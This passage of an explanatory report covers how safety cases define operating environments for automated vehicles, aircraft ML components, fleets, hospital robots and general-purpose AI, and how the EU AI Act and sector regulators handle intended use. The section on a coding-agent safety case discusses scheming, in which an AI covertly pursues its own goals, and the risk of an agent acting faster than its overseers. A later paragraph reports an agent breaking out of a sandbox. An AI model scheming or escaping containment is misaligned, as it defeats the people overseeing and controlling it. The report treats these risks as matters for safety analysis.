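The four cars at the crossroads make the second kind of assumption, since each relies on the car on its right to go eventually. Replacing "eventually" with a deadline exposes the problem, because a car misses a deadline at a definite moment. Suppose each car needs 3 seconds to cross after the car on its right has gone. If it assumes that car will be gone within 5 seconds, it can guarantee to be gone within 8, but the car on its left relies on it being gone within 5. No other numbers work either, because each car's deadline must be 3 seconds later than that of the car on its right, all the way round the circle, so the engineer knows that the junction needs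 another rule.

Promises to respond "eventually" are common in engineering documents. A robotaxi that waits for a remote assistant relies on such a promise unless its safety case includes a maximum waiting time and the number of simultaneous requests for which that maximum holds.

#### Modular claims in practice

Several industries already sell components with conditions attached. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) lists three examples. Under ISO 26262, a supplier can develop a car part without knowing which car it will go into, as long as the supplier states its assumptions of use. Under IEC 61508, a general standard for safety electronics, a component comes with a safety manual. Under the railway standard EN 50129, a component comes with application conditions. In each case, the buyer has to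 show that its own product meets the conditions.

Stating the environment supports a safety claim only if the stated conditions include everything that matters. In *Defeater Cards*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026) study defeaters, which are facts or doubts that undermine a claim in a safety case. In one example, the claim is that a drone can fly safely in the current wind conditions, and the defeater is that there may be unexpected wind shear or turbulence higher up. They expect the safety argument for drones to be split into separate certificates for the drone type, the pilot and the flying conditions, which users will combine in new contexts. The drone certificate could then assume wind measured at flying height while the flying-conditions certificate uses wind measured on the ground, and each would look complete by itself. Gohar and colleagues therefore want every recorded defeater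 to include the operating conditions in which it applies.

### How a larger fleet can invalidate an old claim

Fleet growth uses up the evidence for an old safety claim faster and changes the environment the claim was about.

In *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2021) calculate the first effect. Suppose engineers are 90% sure before launch that a vehicle's design contains no dangerous fault. If the fleet then operates for a while without a mishap, they can be about 94% sure that it will complete five times as much further operation without one. For a fleet of constant size, a year without a mishap would therefore give them that confidence in the next five years.

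A growing fleet covers the same distance in less time. If a factory adds vehicles at a steady rate, the total distance driven grows with the square of time. The fleet reaches six times its first-year total after √6, or about 2.45, years, so one good year supports only about 1.45 more. If the company opens a second, identical factory after five years, the record is still true, but the time regulators have before it runs out drops at once from about 7.2 years to 5.8.

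These results assume that neither the vehicles nor their use changes. Bishop and colleagues think this assumption suits a few heavy trucks in a mine much better than cars on public roads, where developers often update the software. They also point out that the road environment will change as more automated vehicles join it. They suggest it may gradually become more benign, which would make old evidence too pessimistic and therefore safe to rely on. That is possible, but in San Francisco's blackout each additional robotaxi made things harder for the rest.

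The bound for a changed mix of conditions shows how large this second effect could be. Suppose that a fleet's cars are spread at random over a city, and that a car shares its junction with 0.01 others from the fleet on average. It meets two or more of them at once for about 0.005% of the time, which is 150 of the 3 million hours. If the fleet grows tenfold on the same streets, the average becomes 0.1, and the share rises to about 0.5%. Meetings of three or more cars become roughly a hundred times as common per hour of driving. The old record then limits the total rate only to about:

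(3 / 150) × 0.5% = 1 in 10,000 per hour

That is as bad as moving to the snowy city, even though the streets and the weather are the same. Real fleets gather at stations and stadiums, so the trial would probably include more meetings between a fleet's own cars than the example does. But a company can't count these meetings unless it has recorded them.

For a system of systems, the stated environment should therefore include the number of members and the resources they share. A claim for "up to 800 cars in this area, with at least 70 assistants on duty" would be easy to check, and the company would know when to repeat its analysis, whereas one for "city streets in fair weather" would seem to cover a fleet of any size.

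### Can anyone delimit an open road or a general-purpose AI?

A critic could accept this argument and still call it useless for the systems people worry about most. Nobody can list everything that may happen on a city street, and the makers of a general-purpose AI model do not know what their customers will do with it.

A developer can define the operating environment of a car on public streets by limiting it to certain roads, speeds and weather, without predicting every event there. The limit reduces the number of unknown scenarios and makes the evidence relevant, because the developer can test in the same conditions. Some unforeseen events will remain, and the safety case can allow for them with cautious design and a bound on their risk, estimated from representative driving.

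Bloomfield and Rushby would go further and divide a domain into narrow pieces called micro-ODDs, each with its own simple backup. In traffic, the backup could be forward-looking radar that triggers the brakes. On a highway, it could be cameras that look further ahead and slow the car. Since each backup has to handle only one kind of driving, engineers could build it conventionally and understand it fully. The car would also need a reliable way to recognise which piece it is in. Bloomfield and Rushby think this may be simple enough to do without AI, but they have not tested the proposal.

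A developer can make a safety claim easier to support by narrowing the environment, until the claim no longer covers anything a customer wants to do. Almost any car, for example, is safe at walking pace in an empty car park. Barrett and colleagues tell reviewers to check whether a safety case succeeds only because somebody has narrowed the system's boundary.

The objection is much stronger for general-purpose AI. Bloomfield and Rushby agree that when a system has a specific function, engineers can work out its hazards from that function and the place where it will run. For a large language model, engineers would have to consider every function and every environment. The model also faces more demands than any single application built on it, so it should have stronger assurance, although assurance is harder to provide. Bloomfield and Rushby discuss universal rules of conduct, but they find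 contracts easier to understand for systems with a specific job.

#### A safety case for a coding agent

Barrett and colleagues tried to build a safety case for one use of a general-purpose model. In their scenario, an imaginary company called RobotCorp makes robots that work beside people, and it wants an AI agent based on Google's Gemini 2.5 to write the robots' software. They looked at the risk of scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues its own goals. Google DeepMind, which developed Gemini, had already published a safety case about scheming, so RobotCorp tried to use it as part of its own safety case.

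Google DeepMind's safety claim did not fit RobotCorp's needs. It covered use inside Google, where the laboratory could make assumptions about how well people and software oversaw the model. A customer gets the model without that oversight. The claim also concerned severe harm, which reviewers had taken to mean more than $1 billion, while RobotCorp wanted to keep losses below $10 million. The original safety case had unresolved defeaters even for use inside Google.

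RobotCorp's team therefore wrote a new description of what they call the system-in-context. It states what is inside the case's boundary, what belongs to the environment, what is out of scope, and how the system may change while the claim lasts. The boundary enclosed the configured agent, its permissions, the monitoring of its code, and changes that would help the robots withstand harmful code. The environment included the model as supplied, the internet and the rest of the company. The claim lasted three months, and moving to a new version of the model would require fresh checks before the agent could again add code to the company's products.

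Barrett and colleagues report that redefining the system in this way made an infeasible safety case feasible. The wider boundary allowed the team to add controls that did not fit the original description. But the team also made the decision easier by changing it from whether to deploy the agent to whether the company should invest in more controls and evidence. The team had gathered no evidence that the new controls worked, and it left serious doubts unresolved, including whether the agent could act faster than its overseers could respond. The exercise is a good example of how to state an environment for a general-purpose model, but it is weak evidence that such a case would succeed.

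A developer could try to make a claim that holds in every environment by showing either that a model is incapable of the harm or that it is aligned, meaning that it would not cause the harm in any setting. Barrett and colleagues say that either would be very useful to customers, but they expect the first to become untenable for the most capable models and know of no published case of the second kind. Even a claim of incapability depends on unstated conditions. One defeater they list is that tools, memory and accumulated context might give a deployed agent abilities that the model lacked in tests.

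The critic is right that nobody can currently support a single safety claim for every use of a general-purpose model. But a claim still needs a stated environment, because without one it can't be supported. Much of the work of supporting a claim therefore shifts to the companies that deploy the model, which know the setting but often know little about the model. Barrett and colleagues want developers to help by publishing their assumptions of use, known failures and test results for each version.

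AI agents raise another problem because they may be able to change or leave their environment. Barrett and colleagues cite a 2026 incident in which an OpenAI agent broke out of a sandbox, the closed computing environment meant to contain it. They point out that such a system could interact with a practically unlimited environment. A safety case for such an agent that assumes a closed network needs evidence that the network stays closed while the agent is trying to get out.

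## How engineers define the operating environment

Engineers begin with the system, because they can't tell which surroundings matter until they know what it will do there. A robot that loads its own parcels has to cope with heavy boxes on high shelves, whereas one that staff load does not. In SACE, Hawkins and colleagues set out a procedure that starts from the system's tasks:

1. State which tasks the system performs by itself. The office robot in the guidance can't load or unload parcels, so its safety case relies on a person to load them safely. If a person and a system share a task, the developer states who is responsible for what.
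2. List the elements of the environment, including things that have nothing to do with the system's task. A delivery robot has no business with a decorator's ladder, but it can still knock it over.
3. Choose how much detail each element needs.
4. Derive the scenarios. A scene is a snapshot, such as a robot and a member of staff in a corridor. A scenario is a sequence of scenes, such as the two approaching the same corner from opposite directions.
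5. Validate the elements and the scenarios, and record the results.

Developers usually repeat these steps several times. When they work through the corner scenario, for example, they may realise that corridor width matters and add it to the list.

Hawkins and colleagues call choosing the level of detail one of the major challenges. If the office robot's definition lists "walls" without specifying the type, the robot could pass every test in a building with plaster walls. An office with translucent partitions would still fit the definition, even though lidar can miss them. The shuttle bus's definition needs separate entries for children and adults, since children are smaller and more likely to run into the bus's path.

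Developers can also add too much detail. A definition with five wall materials, four kinds of door, six light levels, three floor surfaces and two groups of people has 720 combinations. Replacing the two groups with ten age bands raises this to 3,600, although the robot should probably treat a 35-year-old and a 45-year-old the same way. A reasonable test is whether a distinction could change what the system detects or what it ought to do. Plaster and translucent walls pass this test, but two shades of white paint probably don't.

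### Categories in the road-vehicle standards

Developers of automated road vehicles can start from a standard list. ISO's *Road Vehicles* (2023), the current edition of ISO 34503, sorts the conditions in an operational design domain (ODD) into three categories:

| Category | What belongs in it | Some of the headings |
|---|---|---|
| Scenery | Things with a fixed location | Zones, lanes, signs, road surface, junctions, temporary structures |
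| Environmental conditions | Weather and other surrounding conditions | Temperature, wind, rain, snow, particles in the air, light, connectivity |
| Dynamic elements | Things that move | Other road users, the vehicle itself |

Traffic lights and movable bridges count as scenery because they stay in one place, even though their state changes.

A developer who lists a broad category accepts everything in it. ISO's *Road Vehicles* (2022), a draft of the same standard, gives the example of a car that can handle only light rain, below 2.5 millimetres an hour. Its developer must state that limit, because "rain" would include a downpour. Limits can also depend on each other, as when a car might have a top speed of 70 km/h in dry weather and 40 km/h in rain. They can also include a duration, such as up to two minutes of heavy rain.

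The 2020 edition of PAS 1883, from the British standards body BSI, was a specification that informed ISO 34503. The current edition, *Operational design domain* (2025), is a guide to applying ISO 34503, and BSI removed the parts that the ISO standard had replaced. The guide adds entries for types of motor vehicle and for vulnerable road users, such as pedestrians and cyclists. According to BSI's *PAS 1883 Operational design domain*, its scope also includes detailed examples of wind and rain that vary across an area and over time.

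These categories are incomplete for a system of systems. None of the ISO standard's headings covers the size of a fleet or the number of remote assistants, and the 2022 draft explicitly excludes the role of a human driver or dispatcher from the ODD. Developers may add their own entries, but they would have to think of these without help from the standard list. Before San Francisco's blackout, a robotaxi company could have filled in every heading without writing down how many cars its assistants could help at once.

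### The place of actual deployment

An ODD describes the conditions that designers planned for, which may differ from those where a company deploys the system. *Automated Vehicle Safety Assurance* (2022), a report led by the British engineering firm HORIBA MIRA for the UK's Department for Transport, calls the conditions at the actual location the target operating domain (TOD). ISO 34503 uses almost the same term, "target operational domain".

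Suppose a developer builds a slow shuttle for roundabouts with radii of 4 to 25 metres. If the roundabouts on its route have radii of 4 to 15 metres, the shuttle suits the route, and its ability to handle larger ones doesn't matter. If a survey finds one with a radius of 3.8 metres, the operator can choose another route, or the developer can extend the design and test it again. Without a separate description of the route, they might discover the mismatch only when the shuttle reaches that roundabout.

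HORIBA MIRA argues that a TOD should name a real place. Under its proposal, tests in Greenwich and Coventry alone would not be enough to approve a route in Milton Keynes. Small differences between towns, such as slightly different line markings or an object that reflects radar in a confusing way, could change how a vehicle behaves. People surveying the new route might not notice them.

Naming the place also reduces the number of combinations to test. If 20 parameters describe a scenario and each can take ten values, there are 10²⁰ combinations. A computer that ran a million simulated tests a second would need about 3 million years to try them all. If 12 of the parameters describe the fixed road, such as lane width and the angle of a junction, and the route has 100 distinct locations, only the other eight parameters vary at each location. That leaves 100 × 10⁸, or 10¹⁰, combinations, which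 the same computer could run in under three hours.

In practice nobody would test every combination, and HORIBA MIRA describes ways to sample them, so the real saving would be smaller. The calculation also doesn't measure how often vehicles fail when they move to a new town. Some of the people HORIBA MIRA consulted wanted to approve a vehicle once and deploy it anywhere. HORIBA MIRA thought that was unrealistic for the foreseeable future, but it would accept less testing in a new place if the developer had good evidence from similar ones. British train drivers already work under a comparable rule, since they must qualify for both the train and the route.

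HORIBA MIRA points out that a developer gains little by instead keeping the ODD general but making it extremely narrow. If only one place fits the description, the developer might as well name that place, and if many places fit, the tests have to cover the differences between them.

Even a named place changes, so the timing of a survey matters. A summer survey would miss snow and winter coats. ISO 34503 also uses the term "current operational domain" for the conditions around a vehicle at a given moment. These can fall outside both the ODD and the TOD if something happens that nobody considered.

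### From a whole aircraft to one learned part

A definition for a whole vehicle is still too broad for the developer of one learned part. Aviation engineers divide an aircraft's operating conditions among its subsystems, as they do its other requirements. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) extends this practice to a machine-learning model. Its example uses altitude and Mach number, which is an aircraft's speed divided by the local speed of sound.

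| Level | Mach number | Altitude |
|---|---|---|
| Whole aircraft | All permitted speeds | All permitted altitudes |
| Component that contains the model, for take-off only | 0 to 0.4 | −1,300 to 15,000 feet |
| The model itself | 0 to 0.4 | 0 to 15,000 feet |

The model covers a smaller range than the component around it because the developers had too little data on take-offs below sea level. The component's designers therefore have to keep inputs from those take-offs away from the model and handle them another way, for example with a conventional function.

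The ranges then determine which data the developers need: ordinary values, values at one limit, and combinations of limits that can occur. For example, the model needs no data for a Mach number of 0 at 15,000 feet, because the aircraft would have to be stationary on a runway and no runway is that high.

Developers can check coverage simply by dividing the domain into cells and counting the examples in each. With altitude bands of 1,000 feet and Mach bands of 0.1, the model's domain has 60 cells. The developers might find plenty of examples in every cell and still have missed a parameter, such as air temperature. Adding temperature in five bands makes 300 cells, and some of the hot ones may be empty.

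Temperature matters here because sound travels faster in warm air. An aircraft moving at 100 metres per second is at about Mach 0.31 in air at −15°C but only about Mach 0.28 at 35°C. A model that receives only altitude and Mach number could therefore get an ordinary input in conditions its training data never included. Kaakai and colleagues call such inputs "novelty" data and warn that a monitor may not detect them, because every value is within its range.

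Errors in the data can be just as hard to spot. If a scaling mistake turns 20,000 feet into 2,000, the result looks like a valid take-off altitude. The ranges can also be wrong. Heavy cargo aircraft often exceed Mach 0.4 during take-off, so an airline that used the system on them might be the first to discover the missing requirement. Kaakai and colleagues said in 2023 that aviation standards did not yet have a process for developing an operating domain and verifying that it had been covered.

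### Deriving the domain from data

Experts can often state the range of each parameter but may struggle to describe how the parameters depend on one another. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026) instead derives the domain's boundary from recorded conditions that belong in it.

Each accepted record, xᵢ, gets a smooth bump around it. The height of the bump, which they call affinity, is 1 at the record and falls towards 0 further away. With one parameter, the formula is:

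αᵢ(x) = exp(−(x − xᵢ)² / 2σᵢ²)

The width σᵢ depends on how close the neighbouring records are. An isolated record gets a narrower bump, so that it doesn't bring a large unexplored area into the domain. The method then combines all the bumps:

α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x))(1 − α₂(x)) … (1 − α_N(x))

A condition is inside the domain if its combined affinity reaches a chosen threshold. For example, suppose a robot has run at 1.0 and 1.4 metres per second, and both bumps have a width of 0.2. At 1.2 metres per second, each bump has a height of about 0.61, so the combined affinity is 1 − 0.39², or about 0.85. At 1.8 metres per second, it is about 0.14. A threshold of 0.5 would include 1.2 but not 1.8.

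If developers have records of conditions outside the operating environment, the method adjusts the boundary by shrinking the bumps that contribute most at those points until the affinity there is low enough. Developers also hold back some of the records from inside the environment and use them to set the threshold, so that only a chosen share of records like these, say 10%, should fall outside the boundary.

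Christensen and colleagues tried this on two versions of an aircraft collision-avoidance system, one for vertical and one for horizontal manoeuvres. They already knew both domains, so they could check the results. They used 622,110 records for the vertical system and 385,925 for the horizontal one. More than 99% of the test conditions that the method accepted were inside the known domain. But at the calibrated threshold it accepted only 59% of the valid vertical conditions and 46% of the valid horizontal ones. The loosest thresholds raised these figures only to 63% and 66%, because the records did not cover large parts of the domain.

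Another test removed a region from the vertical domain. A convex hull, the smallest shape without dents that encloses all the data, wrongly accepted 54.7% of the test points in that region. The new method accepted 4.2%, or 0.55% when it was also given records of the region as conditions to exclude.

The method is much better than a simple enclosing shape at excluding gaps in the data, but a system that relied on it might refuse about half of the conditions it could handle. Christensen and colleagues acknowledge a more serious limit, which is that the boundary shows where data are dense, not where operation is safe. If robots have often used a dangerously steep ramp without an accident, the ramp will be inside the domain. The team also did not test what happens if conditions change after data collection or if records are mislabelled. They present the result as one piece of evidence to use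 alongside expert knowledge.

### What human terms leave out

People chose the parameters in both aviation examples. *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?* (Ryan and McDermid, 2024) argues that human-chosen parameters are a problem for neural networks in particular. People describe a road in terms of weather, lanes and signs, but a network processes arrays of numbers, and the description may leave out differences that affect its output. In the paper's example, an image-recognition network labelled street art on a building as a bus. An ODD for a city street might well include buildings and buses, but hardly anyone would think to add murals that a network could mistake for buses.

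The conditions that are difficult for a network may also differ from those that are difficult for people, such as fog. The two shades of white paint, which seemed like needless detail, might matter if the robot uses a camera. Ryan and McDermid expect that a longer, stricter ODD would close a few more gaps but could also give developers false confidence.

One proposal is to start with the human definition of the operating environment and then investigate the trained network to find out where it actually works. Developers would describe the gaps between the two in terms a safety engineer can use, and look for a remedy elsewhere in the system. They would retrain the network only if a gap was dangerous and there was no better way to deal with it. Once the system was in use, monitors would detect the conditions known to be difficult for the network and ideally find more of them. Because retraining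 can move the gaps, developers would also need a quick way to repeat the analysis.

This two-page position paper reports no experiment and presents the approach's feasibility as uncertain. The translation step looks especially hard, because a weakness in a network may not correspond to anything people have a word for. Still, the criticism also applies to domains derived from data. Christensen's method can find a complicated boundary between altitude and speed, but it can't reveal that a parameter is missing from the records.

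### Ten delivery robots in a hospital

An invented example shows how these methods fit together. A hospital wants ten robots to carry medicines and samples between floors, using the same two lifts as staff and patients. The definition for one robot might be:

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Tasks | Carries closed boxes of up to 20 kg and calls lifts by radio. Staff load and unload it. |
| Place | Floors 0 to 4 of the main building of one named hospital, except the operating theatres and the MRI suite |
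| Scenery | Dry, level vinyl floors; corridors at least 2.4 metres wide; plaster walls; glass doors only if they have a strip that lidar can detect |
| Conditions | Light of at least 100 lux; network contact, with gaps of up to 10 seconds |
| People and moving objects | Adults, children, wheelchairs, crutches, drip stands, beds and trolleys |
| Speed | Up to 1.2 metres per second, or 0.5 within 3 metres of a person |

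The developer can derive scenarios from this table, such as a child running out of a ward or a bed waiting outside the lift as the robot leaves it. The developer also has to apply part of the definition to the network that recognises people in camera images. If the training images include few people on crutches, the network's domain has to exclude them for now, and another part of the robot has to detect them. Following Ryan and McDermid, somebody should also check how the network reacts to the life-size photographs of nurses in the entrance hall.

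All of this could be correct for one robot and still omit hazards that arise with ten. The hospital is probably best placed to write the additional entries, because it runs the lifts and decides which other machines may enter. HORIBA MIRA similarly proposes one safety case from a vehicle's manufacturer and another from its operator.

#### Fleet size and lifts

Suppose that two lifts can each make 40 trips an hour, for a total of 80. Staff and patients need 56 trips an hour during the morning peak and 30 at other times, and each robot needs four trips an hour. Ten robots would bring the peak total to 96, so the queue, including patients on trolleys, would grow by 16 trips an hour.

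The hospital decides to use no more than 90% of the lifts' capacity, or 72 trips an hour. That leaves 16 trips an hour for robots during the morning peak and 42 at other times, so the maximum fleet size is four robots during the peak and all ten otherwise.

The definition also needs an entry for the lift doors. If one robot stands directly outside the lift while another is trying to leave, each may wait for the other to move. The hospital therefore allows only one waiting robot per landing, in a marked bay beside the doors.

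#### Network loss and fire alarms

A single robot that loses its network connection can park against the nearest wall without much trouble. If the network fails throughout the building, all ten park at once. In a corridor 2.4 metres wide, one parked robot 0.7 metres wide leaves 1.7 metres, but two robots on opposite sides leave only 1 metre, which is too narrow for a bed 1.1 metres wide. The group definition therefore limits the number of robots on each floor to the number of waiting bays there, and the robots must be able to reach a bay without the network.

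A fire alarm changes several entries in the table at once. Fire doors close, the lifts stop taking ordinary calls and the corridors fill with people. A robot's developer might have tested each change separately, but the hospital has to state what the whole fleet may do when they happen together, for example that no robot may enter a lift and that every robot must stay out of the escape routes. It also has to check that there is enough space for all ten robots away from those routes.

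#### Other makers' robots and software versions

When engineers define the operating environment for robots that deliver medicines, they can easily forget to include another company's cleaning robots. If both kinds of robot give way to anything that moves, they could block a corridor by waiting for each other. The definition could name the permitted model of cleaning robot and state which kind of robot goes first. Any other model would be outside the definition until someone had tested it with the delivery robots.

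The definition should also cover software. In *From Self-Adaptation to Self-Evolution Leveraging the Operational Design Domain*, Weyns and Andersson (2023) point out that each configuration of a system may cover only part of the system's overall domain. In their example, a network of battery-powered sensors can cope with strong radio interference only at its highest power setting, which shortens the network's life to between one and three years. A hospital robot's settings could matter in the same way, so the definition should list the permitted versions and settings. It should also state which versions may run together, because an update may take several days to reach all ten robots. If the new version waits in a different place outside the lifts, robots running different versions could get in each other's way, even if each version works well on its own.

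#### Checking the group definition

The hospital can check much of this against its own records before any robot arrives. If its lift logs include a busy winter week, it can use them to check whether 56 trips an hour is the peak. It might also find that one lift is out of service for a few days each month. With a single lift, 90% of capacity is 36 trips an hour. People need more than that during the morning peak, so no robot could use the lift then, and at other times there would be room for only one robot. The hospital would have to add the number of working lifts to the entry for maximum fleet size.

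## Intended use and operating limits in law and regulation

A maker's published statement of what its product is for helps determine which safety duties apply, what the maker has to prove, and who is legally responsible for any harm if somebody uses the product differently.

### Intended purpose and foreseeable misuse in the EU AI Act

The European Union's 2024 AI Act sets its strictest safety duties for systems it classes as high-risk. Most of these duties fall on the provider, the company that develops a system or sells it under its own name. The organisation that uses the system is called the deployer.

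The AI Act, as amended in July 2026, defines a system's intended purpose as the use its provider intends, "including the specific context and conditions of use" (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The provider's instructions, sales materials and technical documentation all help define this purpose, so a carelessly worded brochure can widen it.

A narrower intended purpose leaves the provider less to prove. The provider has to show that the system performs consistently for that purpose, against thresholds the provider set beforehand. The data must reflect the setting where people will use the system.

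The provider must also evaluate the risks of "reasonably foreseeable misuse". The term means use outside the intended purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour or "interaction with other systems, including other AI systems".

The definition doesn't cover every emergent hazard. It isn't misuse if the delivery and cleaning robots in the hospital example block a corridor while the hospital is using both as their makers intended. But the Act also requires providers to consider the foreseeable risks of normal use, and to make systems as resilient as possible to errors that arise from interaction with other systems. Where relevant, providers must also monitor interaction with other AI systems after sale. Each provider has these duties for its own product, and the Act doesn't require anyone to analyse how all the robots in the corridor behave together.

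One way software can be classed as high-risk is by being a safety component. Software that only makes a service more efficient is not a safety component, but software whose failure would endanger people is one, whatever the provider calls it.

The high-risk duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed sensitive uses, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that have their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices. Systems on the market before those dates are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

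The duties will not apply directly to products such as cars, aircraft and marine equipment, which have their own approval rules. The EU can add similar requirements to those rules. The 2026 amendment moved machinery into this group, and the hospital's delivery robots probably count as machinery.

### How four sectors set and approve limits

| | Medical devices (US) | Aviation (EU) | Road vehicles (UN) | Ships (IMO) |
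|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the limits? | The maker | The company seeking approval | The manufacturer | The company seeking approval |
| Who approves them? | The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), for devices that need its permission | The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) | A national authority, where the law requires approval before sale | The country where the ship is registered |
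| What evidence goes with them? | Accuracy tests and, for some devices, studies with doctors | Data that cover the operating domain, and tests of the model and the system | A safety case, an audit of safety management, and virtual, track and road tests | A risk assessment, simulation and trials |
| What if the use or software changes? | Major changes need new permission; the FDA can agree some software changes in advance | The design change needs approval | The authority reviews changes to the approved type | The company repeats the affected part of the risk assessment; major changes need a new survey |
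| Do the rules cover other makers' systems? | Partly, through guidance on interfaces | Mostly through common equipment standards and airspace rules | Mainly as traffic the vehicle must handle | In principle, with little detail |

These rules differ in legal force. The American device rules are binding, but much of the detail on AI is in guidance. EASA published its first detailed proposals for trustworthy AI in aviation in November 2025, after several years of non-binding guidance.

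The UN's vehicle forum adopted two sets of rules for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). One is UN Regulation 185, for countries that approve vehicle types before sale (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). Under its treaty, countries have six months to object after the UN notifies them, so the regulation could not have been in force by early December 2026. The other is a global technical regulation, which also suits countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

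The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, adopted a code for autonomous cargo ships in May 2026. According to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships*, the code took effect on 1 July but is voluntary. A mandatory version should follow on 1 January 2032, according to Cyprus Mail's *IMO sets course for autonomous ships with first global safety code* (2026).

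#### Who sets the limits

In all four sectors, the company applying for approval writes the limits. This is sensible because the company knows the design best, but it also has a reason to choose limits that are easy to satisfy. The approving authority therefore has to check both that the product is safe within its limits and that the limits match how people will use it.

IMO's code for autonomous ships, included in the *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on its 111th session* (2026), is unusually detailed about operating limits. It calls for a "concept of operations", a document that describes the ship, its remote control centre and the people involved. This document includes an operational envelope for the whole ship, covering such things as the sea area, traffic, weather and radio coverage. Each autonomous function also has its own operational design domain (ODD).

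Separating a function's operational design domain (ODD) from the ship's envelope lets the ship lose one function without abandoning its voyage. For example, fog might take a camera-based lookout outside its ODD while radar and a remote operator keep the ship within its envelope. This is a degraded state under the code.

Under EASA's guidance, the applicant also starts with how people will use a system, then defines the learned part's ODD and shows that the data cover it. The guidance classifies AI by the level of human involvement, from tools that assist a person to systems that act largely or entirely on their own. The same model could therefore need more evidence if an airline used it to make a decision rather than advise on one.

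#### What happens after a change

Makers of AI medical devices often want to retrain their software after approval. In the United States, they can submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes the planned changes, how the maker will test each one, and what risks the changes may bring. If the FDA accepts the plan, the maker can carry out those changes without applying again. For example, a plan might allow retraining for a new model of X-ray machine. Under the FDA's guidance, the device must keep its intended use, so a plan can't allow a device that gives advice to start making decisions.

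EASA's 2024 guidance left out systems that keep learning in service. The UN vehicle rules require manufacturers to monitor and report on their systems after deployment. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) describes this as a way to promote safety over the vehicles' whole life.

The ship code also covers changes that don't alter the software. A ship's certificate lapses if the ship moves to another country's register. If a remote centre approved to control one ship takes on a second, the authority may need to review the assumptions behind the approval. A centre that operates several ships also needs a master plan for dividing watchkeeping and other tasks. Every country that approved the centre's staffing for one of those ships must approve the plan.

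A similar rule for robotaxis would have made fleet size and the number of remote assistants part of the approval in San Francisco. Someone would have had to explain how many assistants were enough, though the rule would not have guaranteed enough for a blackout.

#### What the rules require about other makers' systems

The ship code comes closest to describing emergent hazards. It defines a systemic failure as one that can come from "unforeseen interactions or dependencies" within a system, and it requires risk assessments to consider such hazards, as well as events that could affect several systems at once. But each assessment covers one ship and its remote centres. The code requires compatibility with other systems in a single sentence and sets no test for it.

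Aviation relies more on common behaviour. TCAS units from different makers follow the same technical standard, so their instructions are compatible. The priority rule adopted after Überlingen does the same for pilots' responses. This approach works well for known interactions but helps less with new ones.

Under the UN vehicle rules, a manufacturer's safety case must show that its automated system can safely perform the entire driving task. The safety case treats other makers' cars mainly as part of the traffic. It could miss a slowdown that grows along a line of cars, or a queue of cars waiting for remote help, unless the manufacturer also analysed the line or the fleet.

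FDA guidance from 2017 recommends that medical device makers explain the purpose of each electronic interface and warn users about its limits. A hospital that connects five devices would still have to work out how they might behave together.

### A second reader used to sort patients

Suppose the FDA has cleared a program that looks for collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. Its intended use is as a second reader, which means a doctor examines every image first, then sees the program's marks and decides whether to change the diagnosis. A hospital short of doctors starts using the program by itself to sort patients, sending those it flags to a doctor and the rest home.

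With these invented figures, 100 of 10,000 patients have a collapsed lung:

| | Cases found | Cases missed |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors alone | 90 | 10 |
| Doctors, then the program as second reader | 95 | 5 |
| Program alone | 80 | 20 |

The program halves the number of missed cases when used as a second reader, but the same code used as a sorter misses four times as many cases as the approved arrangement.

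The program finds five of the ten cases that doctors miss. It must therefore find 75 of the 90 that they catch, and miss the other 15. In the approved use, those 15 errors do no harm, provided doctors don't abandon a correct diagnosis because the program flagged nothing. In the new use, 15 patients go home with a condition that a doctor would have noticed. A program used for sorting therefore has to catch the obvious cases as well as the ones doctors tend to miss, which are the ones a second reader is needed for.

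False alarms also have different effects in the two arrangements. If the program wrongly flags 15% of healthy patients, 1,485 people get a false alarm. A doctor who has just read the image can dismiss a false mark in seconds. In the new arrangement, those people join the 80 real cases in a queue of 1,565, of whom only about one in 20 is ill. The original study had no such queue, so it provides no evidence of how long a patient with a collapsed lung would wait.

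The hospital can reuse some of the evidence in the maker's file, but not the most important part:

| Evidence | Does it apply to sorting? |
|---|---|
| Study of doctors with and without the program | No. It measured a doctor and the program together. |
| Accuracy of the program alone | Yes, for similar images, but 80% may be far too low for the new job. |
| Test images from patients whom doctors had chosen to examine | Only if the people the hospital now sorts are similar. |
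| Instructions and training for doctors | Mostly not. Nobody reviews the images of patients the program clears. |
| Years of use with few complaints | Hardly. Doctors were correcting the program's misses, probably without reporting them. |
| Checks that the code works as written, and security tests | Mostly yes. |

The program has never sorted patients unaided. Under Bishop and Povyakalo's rule for a changed mix of conditions, its complaint record therefore gives no useful upper limit on how often it will cause harm in that role.

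The FDA's separate category for radiology triage software wouldn't cover this use either. Software in that category alerts doctors to urgent images so that they can read those first, but doctors still read every image. To sell the program for unaided sorting, the maker would need new permission, and would probably have to support its request with a study of missed cases and waiting times.

#### Who answers for the new use

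If the maker did nothing to encourage the new use, the hospital is the obvious party to hold responsible. American device law generally lets doctors treat a patient with a cleared device in ways it wasn't cleared for. That rule is hard to apply here because the hospital has removed the doctor from the decision to send someone home.

The AI Act does not make clear whether a hospital that changes only its own procedures takes over the provider's duties. A deployer takes them over if it changes the purpose of a system that was not high-risk and so makes it high-risk, but a diagnostic program like this one would probably be high-risk already. The deployer of a high-risk system takes over the duties if it puts its own name on the system or makes a "substantial modification", which the Act defines as a change to the system. The hospital could argue that it has not changed the system.

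Other rules partly fill this gap. The Act requires deployers to follow the instructions for use, so the hospital would be in breach. The EU's separate medical device law imposes the manufacturer's obligations on anyone who changes a device's intended purpose, though lawyers could dispute whether a hospital does so by misusing a device internally.

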